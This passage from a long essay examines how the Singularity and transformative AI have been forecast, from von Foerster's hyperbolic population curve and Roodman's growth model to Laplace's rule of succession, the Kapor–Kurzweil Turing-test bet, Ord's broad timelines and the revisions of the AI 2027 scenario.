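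Von Foerster and colleagues had another reason for confidence. They calculated that Charlemagne, given the evidence of his time, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. In 1960 they had to extend the curve by only 4% in calendar years beyond their last estimate. But that extension covered more doublings of the population than their data did. On their formula, the population doubles fewer than five times between the time of Christ and 1958, more than five times between 1958 and the middle of 2025, and then infinitely often in the year and a half before the predicted date.

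The claim about Elizabeth I also looks doubtful now. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, refitted the curve with population estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that no single curve fits the whole period. Growth before 1700 fits a slower curve, which becomes infinite in the year 3130. Growth from 1700 to 2000 fits a hyperbola that becomes infinite in 2030. Yakovenko attributes the acceleration to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. An analyst in 1700 with perfect records and the right mathematics would have predicted a date eleven centuries later than 2030, because nothing in the records showed that the Industrial Revolution was coming.

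The date also depends on the exponent. Yakovenko describes an earlier analysis in which Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 as final years with data up to 2000. All three gave decent fits, with exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. *End of the world in 2026?* gets a reasonable fit even with a date near 2100 and an exponent of 1.17. Curves with final dates seventy years apart can therefore look much the same over the period with data.

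### A peak in 2030

A real population can't become infinite, so Yakovenko rounds off the hyperbola:

N = 2.63 × 10¹¹ ÷ √((2030 − t)² + 32²)

Long before 2030, the 32² term makes almost no difference, so the curve is nearly the same as the old one. Close to 2030, the term keeps the denominator from approaching zero. The population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030, then falls as fast as it rose, to 5.82 billion by 2062.

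This fits the slowdown since 2000 well, but it is already doubtful as a forecast. Popular Science puts the current population at around 8.3 billion, above the predicted peak, although Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which run slightly lower than the UN's. The UN expects a peak of 10.3 billion in the 2080s, according to Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026). Even in the UN's low-birth-rate scenario, which Wood Mackenzie describes, the population peaks at 8.9 billion in 2053 and is still 7.0 billion in 2100. Yakovenko predicts a much steeper fall because he chose a symmetrical curve, and no separate evidence about births or deaths supports that prediction. He accepts that the decline may start a decade or two later than 2030 and thinks this would hardly matter on the scale of human history, but it matters a good deal for forecasting a date.

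Yakovenko organized a conference in Vienna for 12 and 13 November 2026. The programme, Complexity Science Hub's *13 November 2026 Doomsday Conference*, listed mathematical singularities, better predictions and "the necessity of shifting the doomsday from time to time" as topics. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026) reports that participants also discussed superintelligent computers, killer robots and whether a failed warning can still do some good. Warnings about the ozone layer, for example, led governments to act, and the layer began to recover.

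Von Foerster's warning is a less clear case. The world's birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, which is about the cut he and his students asked for. But parents wanted fewer children for their own reasons, and probably few of them had read the warning in *Science*.

### Curves that need a threshold

A hyperbola has one advantage for forecasters. Anyone who accepts the curve gets nearly the same date whichever very high threshold they use to define the event. On the 1960 formula, the population reaches 100 billion in January 2025 and a thousand times that less than two years later, on the last day before the curve becomes infinite.

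An exponential curve is finite at every date, so it gives no date for the Singularity until someone chooses a threshold. The same is true of Kurzweil's steeper double exponential, which has no feature that marks 2045. At the recent doubling time of sixteen months, a threshold a thousand times higher would delay his date by about thirteen years.

Birchenall's joke forecast has the same difficulty. He calculates that if the world's population shrank by 0.77% a year, as Japan's does now, the planet would be empty on 5 May 3108. But at that constant rate, about two million people would still be alive on that day. A constant percentage decline never reaches zero, so the date depends on some further assumption.

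A growth curve that becomes infinite at a particular time gives a date for the Singularity, but the curve must fail before that date because nothing physical becomes infinite. An exponential curve might hold all the way to the event, but the forecaster then has to say how much computing the Singularity requires, and the past growth of computing doesn't settle that.

### Roodman's probabilities for an explosion

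The most careful attempt to put probabilities on such a date is Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), which studies estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Roodman thought output was a better measure of people's capacity to innovate than population.

His model has a feedback loop like the one in the population formula, and he shows how it can arise from ordinary economics. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, produces one unit of output, and invests enough to double all four. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, to 4. The economy now has four times as much to invest, so each input rises from 2 to 6, which multiplies output by 3 × 3, to 36. Growth speeds up each time because a richer economy can pay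 for more research. The economist Robert Solow's standard model avoids this by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, however much the economy produces.

Roodman also added random shocks to his model. Output tends to grow faster as it gets larger, but the shocks push it up or down, and their effects carry forward. When he simulated history from 10,000 BCE, the median year in which output became infinite was 1527. Starting from the actual output of 2019, the median was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and the probability that output would never become infinite was 1 in 10⁶⁹.

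The last figure is far too small to be anyone's real degree of belief, and Roodman doesn't offer it as his. He explains in a footnote that the calculation includes the randomness of history and uncertainty about the model's constants, but not uncertainty about whether the model has the right structure. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that world output doesn't follow a law of this form, and a 50% chance of an explosion in that case. Their probability of no explosion is 10%, and the 1 in 10⁶⁹ makes no visible difference to it. Roodman's range is wider than the one from 1960 and much better derived, but it also leaves out the possibility that the model's structure is wrong.

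He tested the model's structure, which von Foerster and colleagues had not done. He refitted the model to the data up to various past dates and checked where the next actual figure fell among its simulated futures. If the model were right, the actual figures should be spread evenly across the simulated percentiles. Instead, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, and all four figures since 1990 were low. The economy accelerated more suddenly in the nineteenth century than the model allows, and it has grown more slowly and steadily in recent decades.

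Roodman doesn't expect infinite output either. When he added natural resources that a growing economy uses up, his model produced a collapse instead of an explosion. In his technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), he takes the results as a sign that the world economy is unstable over the long run and that the range of possible futures is wide. His evidence supports this more modest conclusion better than it supports the date 2047. It means little that 2047 is close to Kurzweil's 2045, because the two dates refer to different events.

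### Did the trend end in 1960?

The low figures since 1990 may mean that the old acceleration has stopped for good. In a 2019 essay, Scott Alexander called 1960 the year the Singularity was "cancelled". For most of history, he argued, more people meant more ideas, better technology and more food, which in turn meant more people. Around 1960, families began to have fewer children as they grew richer, so economic growth no longer made the number of inventors grow ever faster.

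Economic theory gives this considerable support. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) argues that models in which people produce technology, combined with the fall in birth rates, can explain both the long acceleration and the steady growth that followed. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, also by Davidson, adds that new ideas get harder to find in the most plausible models, so these models need an exponentially growing population just to keep economic growth exponential. Growth accelerates in them only if extra output also increases the population.

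The year 1960 fits population better than it fits technology. Davidson notes that output per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate for 150 years, so growth there stopped accelerating long before birth rates fell worldwide. Growth in total world output held up longer, partly because poorer countries such as China were catching up.

Alexander's argument allows for explosive growth to resume, because AI could restore the link between wealth and the number of researchers. If AI systems can do research, a richer economy can buy more computer chips and run more artificial researchers on them, without waiting twenty years or more for a larger generation to grow up. Roodman, too, considers AI the most plausible way for explosive growth to resume.

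This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks the slowdown rules out another acceleration. But the loop would close fully only if AI could do nearly all of the research, because the number of human researchers grows slowly. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that the link partly works inside one company, but world economic growth has not yet changed comparably. Birchenall's caution about population applies here too. He grants that current rates of progress in AI may be real and important, but he doesn't think they prove that growth must keep accelerating forever.

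If AI does take over research, Roodman's twelve thousand years of population and output figures are a reason to expect much faster economic growth afterwards. But the date of that growth would depend on when AI becomes capable enough, and the figures contain almost no information about that.

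## What "it will never happen" asserts and what could refute it

A forecaster who can't get a date from a growth curve can still predict that the Singularity will happen at some point. Someone who distrusts such forecasts can predict, with as little commitment, that it never will. The table compares these two claims with two that have dates, assuming for now that everyone would agree on whether the event had happened.

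| Claim | What would confirm it | What would refute it | When we would know at the latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will happen | The event, whenever it comes | Nothing anyone could observe | No limit |
| It will happen by 2045 | The event by the end of 2045 | No event by the end of 2045 | End of 2045 |
| It will not happen before 2226 | No event by the end of 2225 | The event before 2226 | End of 2225 |
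| It will never happen | Nothing anyone could observe | The event, whenever it comes | No limit |

The two undated claims differ because of an asymmetry that the philosopher Karl Popper made famous. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* illustrates it with unicorns and swans. Finding one unicorn would prove that unicorns exist, but a failed search can't prove that they don't, because there might be one somewhere else. A single black swan would refute "all swans are white", but no number of white swans can prove it.

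"It will happen" means that the Singularity will occur on some date, while "it will never happen" rules out every future date. If the Singularity occurred, it would prove the first claim and refute the second. However long we wait without one, neither claim is settled, because it could still happen later. Human extinction might make the second claim true, but nobody would be left to confirm it.

Popper counted a claim as scientific only if some observation could refute it. "It will never happen" meets that standard because a Singularity would refute it, but "it will happen" does not, because it sets no deadline. Popper's own example of a claim that fails was that some series of Latin couplets, recited in the right way at the right time and place, makes the Devil appear. Nobody could refute this, because there is always another series to try. But passing Popper's test doesn't make a claim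 likely, since "nobody will ever eat breakfast again" also passes.

Adding a date to the claim removes the asymmetry because there are then only finitely many years to check. "Never" can't be more probable than "not before 2226" because it is the stronger claim. Anyone confident of "never" should therefore be happy to bet on a dated version, and a few people have made such bets.

### Denials with a deadline

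In 2002 the science writer John Horgan bet the physicist Michio Kaku that by 2020 nobody would have won a Nobel Prize for string theory or any other unified theory of nature's forces. The Long Now Foundation's *12 long bets and predictions about 02020* (2020) reports that the 2019 physics prize went to James Peebles, Michel Mayor and Didier Queloz, none of whom works on such theories, so Horgan won. He had to be right about only eighteen years, and string theory could still win a prize in 2040.

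In *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) made a similar wager about AI. Kapor predicted that no computer would have passed the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil took the other side. The $20,000 stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules. Three human judges interview four candidates, one computer and three people whom the judges don't know. Each judge exchanges text messages with each candidate for two hours, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all. The computer then has to meet two conditions:

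- At least two of the three judges take it for a human.
- When the judges rank the candidates from least to most human, its median rank is at least as high as those of two of the three people.

A committee of three, with one member for each side and one neutral member, chooses the judges and works out the details. A test session has at least three rounds of these interviews, but the rules don't specify how many of them the computer must pass. The rules also define a human as someone whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, inside or outside the body. Read strictly, this definition could exclude anyone who thinks with the help of a chatbot, which may make suitable judges scarce by 2029.

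The bet is still open, although language models have passed much shorter tests. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people exchange messages with a human and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then pick the human. They picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to play a particular human character. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, that rate fell to 36% without the character, and a separate replication allowed fifteen minutes. The bet allows two hours, and its judges will probably be better at exposing a machine than the participants in these studies.

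Kapor had argued that most human knowledge is tacit, and that a machine can't acquire it from books because people learn it through their bodies and feelings and never write it down. The results at San Diego count against this, since GPT-4.5 learned mainly from text and still passed for human by being as informal and fallible as a person. But the judges had only five minutes, which left little time to ask about the things Kapor had in mind. In September 2025, forecasters answering Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass the bet's own test in time. A prediction market, *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, stood at 60% that July, and models have improved a great deal since then.

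A machine could also fail the test by being too capable. People commenting on another market, *AGI When?*, argued over what should happen if the judges spotted the computer because it was obviously more intelligent than any human. One of them thought nobody would train an AI to lie as thoroughly as the test demands, which would let Kapor win on a technicality. The rules allow changes if they don't serve Turing's purpose of detecting human-level intelligence, so the two men could change them if they agreed this had happened.

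### How a vague event protects both sides

If it takes several pages of rules to define passing the Turing test, a bet on the Singularity would need far more. AI Impacts could not tell which event Kurzweil means by the Singularity. Unless people agree on the event beforehand, they cannot reliably use the table to confirm or refute even the dated claims.

The three developments that Good, Vinge and Kurzweil had in mind were self-improving machines, an unforeseeable future, and the merger of people with machines. Suppose, for simplicity, that each has an even chance of happening by 2045 and that they are independent. An optimist who counts any one of them as the Singularity has a 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% chance of being right that it will happen by then. A denier who requires all three has the same chance of being right that it won't. There is a 75% chance that one or two will happen, in which case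 both people will be right by their own definitions, even if they agree on all the facts.

Something like this has already happened with the Turing test. In 2014, the organizers of a competition announced that a chatbot had passed by posing as a thirteen-year-old writing in a second language. Kurzweil was among those who rejected the claim (Kastrenakes, *Google futurist Ray Kurzweil and other experts say chatbot didn’t pass*). He expected no single day on which machines would pass, because people define the test differently. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, finds that some people today think language models have passed and are therefore intelligent, others think they have passed but aren't intelligent, and others think they haven't passed.

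A comment in the journal *Nature* in February 2026 argued that human-level AI already exists. According to ZDNet Korea's *튜링테스트는 통과했지만…AI가 사람처럼 생각할 필요가 있을까*, the comment criticizes sceptics for retreating a little after each success and predicting failure at the next step. Some sceptics do this, but changing a test isn't always evasive. In 2002 Kurzweil wrote that no set of tricks would let a machine pass a properly designed Turing test without full human intelligence. Bergen now thinks the test increasingly measures how human a machine seems, because the models passed by making human mistakes rather than displaying knowledge. Someone who learns this can reasonably ask for a different test, provided they name it before a machine passes it.

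Deniers could do the same for the Singularity. Landgrebe and Smith's claim about crows comes close, because a robot that survived for a year in an unfamiliar wood would be strong evidence against it. Walsh, who denies only the explosion, might name as his test three successive generations of AI, each built without human researchers, much better than the last and finished in less time. If that happened and he still denied an explosion, he would at least have to explain why he no longer accepted the test.

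### "Never" and "impossible"

Kapor granted that computers might be able to show creativity ("Not impossible, yes") but thought it too unlikely to justify believing that a computer would pass. His argument therefore didn't depend on machines being unable to think. Under the rules, he would also win if a machine capable of passing existed but nobody entered it.

If something is impossible, it never happens, but something can also be possible and never happen. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus gave the example of a jewel that someone could break, even if nobody ever will. Similarly, people might be able to build a machine that sets off an intelligence explosion, but die out or permanently ban the research before building it.

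The two claims therefore need different support. An argument that the Singularity is impossible covers every future date at once, and a proof would settle the question without waiting to see what happens. In 1837 the mathematician Pierre Wantzel proved that no method using only a compass and an unmarked ruler can divide every angle into three equal parts. His proof established that nobody will ever find such a method, which no number of failed attempts could have done. Someone who thinks the Singularity is possible but will never happen has to argue that something will stop it on every path, for as long as there are people or machines that might try.

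Human-level machines will be built only if they are possible, people keep trying to build them, and nothing stops them. Because brains are physical, there is a strong argument that such machines are possible, but optimists sometimes conclude from this alone that someone is certain to build them eventually.

#### Diodorus's argument

The Greek philosopher Diodorus Cronus, who lived around 300 BC, held that "it will never happen" and "it cannot happen" are equivalent. He defined the impossible as what neither is nor ever will be the case (Cocchiarella, *Diodorus's Master Argument*). If Diodorus was right, a jewel that nobody ever breaks could not have been broken.

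His defence of this was known as the Master Argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Diodorus Cronus* quotes a later report that he found a conflict among three statements:

1. Every past truth is necessary.
2. The impossible does not follow from the possible.
3. Something is possible that neither is true nor will be.

Diodorus kept the first two and gave up the third. Nobody knows exactly how he derived the conflict, but one modern reconstruction, applied to the Singularity, goes as follows. Suppose the Singularity never happens. Then it was already true yesterday that it never would. Nobody can change the past, so this truth about yesterday is now necessary. If the Singularity did happen, it would follow that yesterday's truth had been false, which is impossible. Since the impossible doesn't follow from the possible, the Singularity isn't possible.

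The weak point is the claim about yesterday. Yesterday's rainfall is fixed, but "It was true yesterday that the Singularity would never happen" is mostly about the future despite its past tense, so it's far from obvious that it is fixed in the same way. Chrysippus and Diodorus's own pupil Philo both rejected Diodorus's account of possibility. Accepting it wouldn't help forecasters, because if "impossible" only means "will never happen", the Singularity's impossibility can't be a reason to think it won't happen.

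#### Whether a forecast is true already

The reconstruction also assumes that a prediction is already true or false when someone makes it. Aristotle questioned this with the example of a sea battle that may or may not take place tomorrow. If it is true today that there will be a battle, the admirals seem to have no choice about whether to fight. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents* describes a tradition, going back to Aristotle, which holds that sentences about such open events are neither true nor false in advance.

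Arthur Prior, who founded tense logic in the twentieth century partly under Diodorus's influence, distinguished two readings of "will". On the first, which he named after William of Ockham, "the Singularity will happen" is true today if the Singularity happens in the future that actually comes about. Either "it will happen" or "it will never happen" is therefore already true, although nobody can know which. On the second, named after Charles Peirce, "the Singularity will happen" is true today only if the Singularity happens in every future that is still possible. If it happens in some of them and not in others, "it will happen" and "it will never happen" are both false today.

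Forecasts use the first reading. A 6% probability of never is confidence that the event won't happen, not that this is already settled. The payout to charity from Kapor and Kurzweil's bet likewise depends on what happens by the end of 2029, whether or not the result was already fixed in 2002.

### What seventy years without a Singularity show

AI got its name from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Seventy years have passed since then without a Singularity, leaving aside the claims of executives who say it has begun. Each of those years fits the claim that it will never happen, much as each white swan fits the claim that all swans are white. In 1774, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way to calculate how far such a run supports a prediction. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023) trace the history of his method in *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession*.

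Let θ be the chance that a year passes without the event, and assume that it is the same every year. We don't know θ, so Laplace's method starts by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. For a given θ, the chance of n years in a row without the event is θⁿ. The average over all values of θ is

∫₀¹ θⁿ dθ = 1 ÷ (n + 1)

By the same calculation, the chance of n + m years without the event is 1 ÷ (n + m + 1). If the first n years have already passed, we divide the second figure by the first:

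chance of m more years without the event = (n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1)

With n = 70 and m = 200, this gives 71 ÷ 271, or about 26%.

Nobody should take the 26% very seriously. For n = 0 and m = 1 the formula gives ½, so someone who used it in 1956 would have seen an even chance of a Singularity within a year. The philosopher of science John Norton warns that precise figures from Laplace's rule may be artefacts of the method. Wagenmakers and colleagues also give a more flexible version, in which a number α controls how likely the event seemed at the start:

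chance of m more years without the event = (n + α) ÷ (n + α + m)

Laplace's rule is the case α = 1. If α = 99, the event has a 1% chance of happening in the first year, which is much closer to what a sensible person might have thought in 1956. The chance of 200 more years without it rises to 169 ÷ 369, or 46%.

Both versions also treat the years as interchangeable, so 2026 counts no more than 1957 in predicting 2027. That is wrong for AI, because no machine in 1957 was speeding up the work of an AI company, as METR found machines doing at Anthropic. The rule is therefore a poor way to date the Singularity. It is more useful for showing how far a record of uneventful years can support the claim that it will never happen.

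| Chance of no Singularity | Laplace's rule | 1% chance in the first year | 1% chance in the first year, after giving "never" 50% at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the next year | 98.6% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| In the next 19 years, to the end of 2045 | 79% | 90% | 96% |
| In the next 200 years | 26% | 46% | 80% |
| In the next 1,000 years | 7% | 14% | 68% |
| Ever | 0% | 0% | 63% |

Under Laplace's rule, the chance falls towards zero as m grows, and a longer record only slows the fall. The nineteenth-century mathematician Augustus De Morgan calculated that if 100 cases have all gone one way and 1,000 remain, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against all the rest going the same way. Zabell (1989) describes how people saw a similar result by the philosopher C. D. Broad as a serious setback for attempts to justify scientific laws by probability, since a law covers far more cases than anyone can examine.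 The statistician Harold Jeffreys objected that such low confidence in general laws "does not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's".

Laplace's method gives "never" a probability of zero because of its starting assumption, not because of the evidence. "Never" corresponds to the single value θ = 1. The method starts by spreading probability evenly over all the values from 0 to 1, so each single value gets exactly zero, and no evidence can raise it. Jeffreys and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch concluded that a general law needs some probability of its own at the start. In 1932, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane worked out the effect of giving it one.

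Haldane's calculation compares how probable seventy years without the Singularity would be under each hypothesis. Such a record was certain if "never" is true, but under Laplace's assumption it had only a 1 in 71 chance if "never" is false. The record therefore multiplies the odds of "never" by 71. Someone who began at even odds would now be 98.6% sure that the Singularity will never happen, which is absurd.

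It is absurd because the only alternative to "never" in that calculation was a Singularity with an even chance of arriving in 1957. If "never" is false and the first-year chance was 1% instead, the probability of seventy years without the event was 99 ÷ 169, or 59%. The record then multiplies the odds of "never" by only 1.7, which raises its probability from 50% to 63%, as in the table. The decades since 1956 are therefore strong evidence against expecting the Singularity almost at once, but weak evidence against expecting it to take a century. How probable "never" becomes also depends on the probability it started with, and the 50% used here is only an illustration.

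In the 1950s, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap developed a theory that also gave zero probability to a law that every case will be of one kind. It predicted the next case only from the number of past cases of each kind. Jaakko Hintikka and others later let the predictions also depend on how many kinds of outcome people had seen. Such a law can then have a positive probability as long as every case so far has fit it. The first exception reduces that probability to zero. The physician Galen had roughly this idea in the second century. If a medicine has worked every time, it may be one that always works, but a single patient's death would show that it isn't.

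### The record of "never"

In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte declared that people would never know the chemical composition of the stars. Scientists proved him wrong within a generation, according to the American Institute of Physics. In 1859 Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen found that each element, when heated, gives off light in its own pattern of coloured lines, and that dark lines in sunlight match those patterns. Joseph Fraunhofer had described 574 of the dark lines before Comte wrote.

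Comte was right that astronomers could only look at stars, but he wrongly assumed that they would need a sample to learn what one is made of. Landgrebe and Smith make a similar assumption when they say that engineers would have to emulate the brain. A claim that something will never happen can be right about every method its author considered and still be wrong because another method works.

Confident optimism has failed as well. The University of Seville's *Comte and Hilbert* pairs Comte with the mathematician David Hilbert, who said in 1930 that in mathematics "we must know, we shall know". Hilbert hoped for a mechanical method that could decide whether any mathematical statement is provable. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no such method exists, refuting a promise that had no date and so could not have been refuted by waiting.

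Observation can't confirm an undated denial, so the only ones ever settled are those that proved false, however accurate most denials are. The examples that people who expect the Singularity like to cite, such as Comte and the experts who said that heavy machines would never fly, are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. Undated predictions that something will happen have the opposite bias, because observation can't refute them. Dated bets like Horgan's avoid both biases, but there are too few of them to give a useful success rate.

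The denial that anyone will build a perpetual motion machine has held up much better. The Paris Academy of Sciences stopped examining proposals for such machines in 1775, and nobody has built one in the two and a half centuries since. Laplace's rule, applied only to the list of failed machines, would give the denial no chance of holding forever. But physicists also have the law of conservation of energy, which they have tested in engines, chemical reactions and particle collisions, few of which had anything to do with perpetual motion. De Morgan made the general point in 1847 that the rule's figures are minimums, and that a well-founded belief in uniform laws can make one observation count for as much as many would without it.

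Physics supports the claim that computing power will never become infinite, but hardly anyone disputes that. No known law prevents machines from matching people or from designing better machines. The case against an intelligence explosion rests mainly on evidence of diminishing returns in research. Such evidence can make "never" more or less likely, but no known law comparable to the conservation of energy implies that returns must always shrink fast enough to prevent an explosion.

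## One date or a spread of dates

Horgan could win his bet against Kaku because the two men had agreed on a year. A named date lets other people find out who was right, and it stops a forecaster from explaining away every delay. Kurzweil has long defended dates on practical grounds. He has explained that he began studying trends as an inventor because a product takes years to develop, and even a good idea usually fails if it doesn't suit the world when the product comes out.

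That argument is sound for the price of computing, which anyone can check every year. A company whose product comes out too early can wait for cheaper chips, but people who had prepared for a Singularity in 2045 could not get more time if it came in 2030. They need to know how likely 2030 is, and they can't work that out from a single forecast of 2045.

In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research, a group that works on AI safety, expected Anthropic's prediction to be clearly false by the middle of 2027. Few forecasts about "the coming decades" could be proved wrong so soon. But Redwood found it unclear what probability Anthropic had in mind, though phrases such as "we expect" sounded like more than 50%. A miss would be a much more serious error if the company meant 95% than if it meant 55%. When a forecast gives a date without a probability, a miss doesn't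 show how badly the forecaster misjudged the evidence.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

In *Broad timelines*, published in March 2026, Toby Ord argues that most people should spread their probability for the arrival of transformative AI over a wide range of dates, rather than expect it soon or late, because the evidence isn't good enough to justify a narrower range.

Ord starts from the disagreement among experts. In January 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI more capable than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. A month later he called it almost certain by 2030. Ege Erdil's median date for the full automation of remote work was 2045. Someone who adopts a narrow range of years has to believe that most of the equally well-informed people whose forecasts fall outside it are wrong. Ord thinks this is overconfident, because in disputes between equally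 well-informed people the other side is right about half the time.

The experts' forecasts are also wider than their reputations suggest. Ord cites a 2023 summary of leading forecasts by the research group Epoch AI, in which every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide. His main example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for predicting very early dates. Kokotajlo's forecast for AI at the level of top experts peaked in 2028 and had a median of 2030, but its 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. The table below shows how Ord divides this forecast by American presidential terms. The last column adds the chance that the AI arrives in each term if it has not arrived earlier.

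| Period | Kokotajlo's probability | Chance if it has not happened before |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of the current term, to January 2029 | 28% | 28% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 49% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 35% |
| Later | 24% | – |

The next term is the most likely one, but a government that planned only for that term would have a 65% chance of being wrong. The last column falls after 2033. If AI of this kind hasn't arrived by then, Kokotajlo would take that as a sign that it is harder than he thought and expect a longer wait.

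Ord imagines explaining this forecast to an intelligent policymaker, who concludes that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen and that it could be next year or six presidential terms away. Ord admits that this summary undersells the forecast, but he prefers it to giving the median of four years, because almost everyone would take "four years" to mean three to five.

Ord's own forecast is wider still, with a median of 2038 for transformative AI and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years, or roughly 2029 to 2126. He gives about a one-in-five chance that it arrives within five years. Someone with this forecast can truthfully say both that AI might transform the world in a few years and that it will probably take more than ten. Ord suspects that people with short and long timelines disagree partly because each side stresses one of these facts.

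Ord also worries that most people will treat a named year as the point at which they can start complaining, although academics may hope that people will read it as a median. He expected people to complain in 2027 about a scenario that Kokotajlo had helped to write.

### How *AI 2027* became a date

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story in which AI companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence during 2027. They chose to be concrete because claims about the future are often frustratingly vague, and accepted that they would be depicting one of many possible futures. The story reached a large audience, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that US vice president JD Vance had read it.

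When the group published the scenario in April 2025, it considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when he began the project and 2028 by publication, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. Few readers knew this, and the title gave only the year 2027.

The complaints began well before 2027. In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that his forecast was now around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, treated this as if a scheduled event had been called off, and reported that a White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, was angry about having been misled. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner reported in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* that Kokotajlo had "rolled back" his timeline.

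The forecasters replied in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). They wrote that they had never been confident of 2027, and that several newspapers had compared the most likely year in their old forecast with a date near the middle of their new one. Some had also attributed to Kokotajlo a date calculated on the group's website from Lifland's assumptions. Kokotajlo's median had moved later, from 2028 to the end of 2030, but the newspapers made the change look about a year larger. The group accepted some of the blame because it had not reported its medians very prominently.

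Marcus's more consequential mistake was to conclude that AGI was not coming in Donald Trump's second term "and never was". A median of 2030 allows for earlier dates. The forecast in the table, which Kokotajlo published a few months after Marcus wrote, still gives a 28% chance of AI at the level of top experts before that term ends.

The group has published enough of its old forecasts to show how they changed. The table gives median dates for AGI, though the definitions were looser in the early years. The last row is approximate because AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports only that both medians moved about a year and a half earlier.

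| Date of the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's median in April 2026 was almost the same as five years earlier, while Lifland's had moved by more than 25 years. A newspaper that reported every change in Kokotajlo's median since 2021 could have described repeated delays and several dramatic accelerations, even though his view changed little overall.

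On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its findings about Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was already speeding up research as much as the scenario had depicted for five months later. All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define it roughly as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group now considers its scenario, which Marcus called postponed, close to being back on schedule.

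#### A story that people can grade

The detail that made *AI 2027* easy to misread also made it possible to check before 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with what had happened and found that progress on the measurable ones had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July they put it at about 75%. The scenario starts in April 2025, or 2025.25, so a constant pace gives

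actual date = 2025.25 + (date in the scenario − 2025.25) ÷ pace

In the scenario, AI systems can replace a company's programmers by the start of 2027. At 75% of the scenario's pace, this would happen in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. Nobody could adjust a median of 2028 this way, because a median alone implies nothing in particular about 2025.

Critics can use the scenario in the same way. In November 2026, Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research work than the scenario projected. At an 80% success rate, the length of tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the scenario implied. Naam used data from OpenAI and Google and hardly any from Anthropic, while METR studied only Anthropic and measured progress mainly on well-defined tasks, so both could be right about what they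 measured. A forecast that put nearly all its probability on 2027 would be hard to justify when new evidence pointed in two directions in the same month.

### How one model gives many dates

A forecasting method with uncertain inputs automatically produces a spread of dates, so a spread doesn't mean the forecaster has no method. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* contains a model simple enough to work through by hand. It predicts when the leading company will reach the Automated Coder milestone, at which the company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI.

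The model starts from the "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the useful quantity is the uplift minus 1, and the model assumes that this quantity doubles at regular intervals:

waiting time = doubling time × log₂[(uplift required − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. The other rows each change one input, using values that the update also discusses.

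| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift required | Date of the Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | April 2030 |

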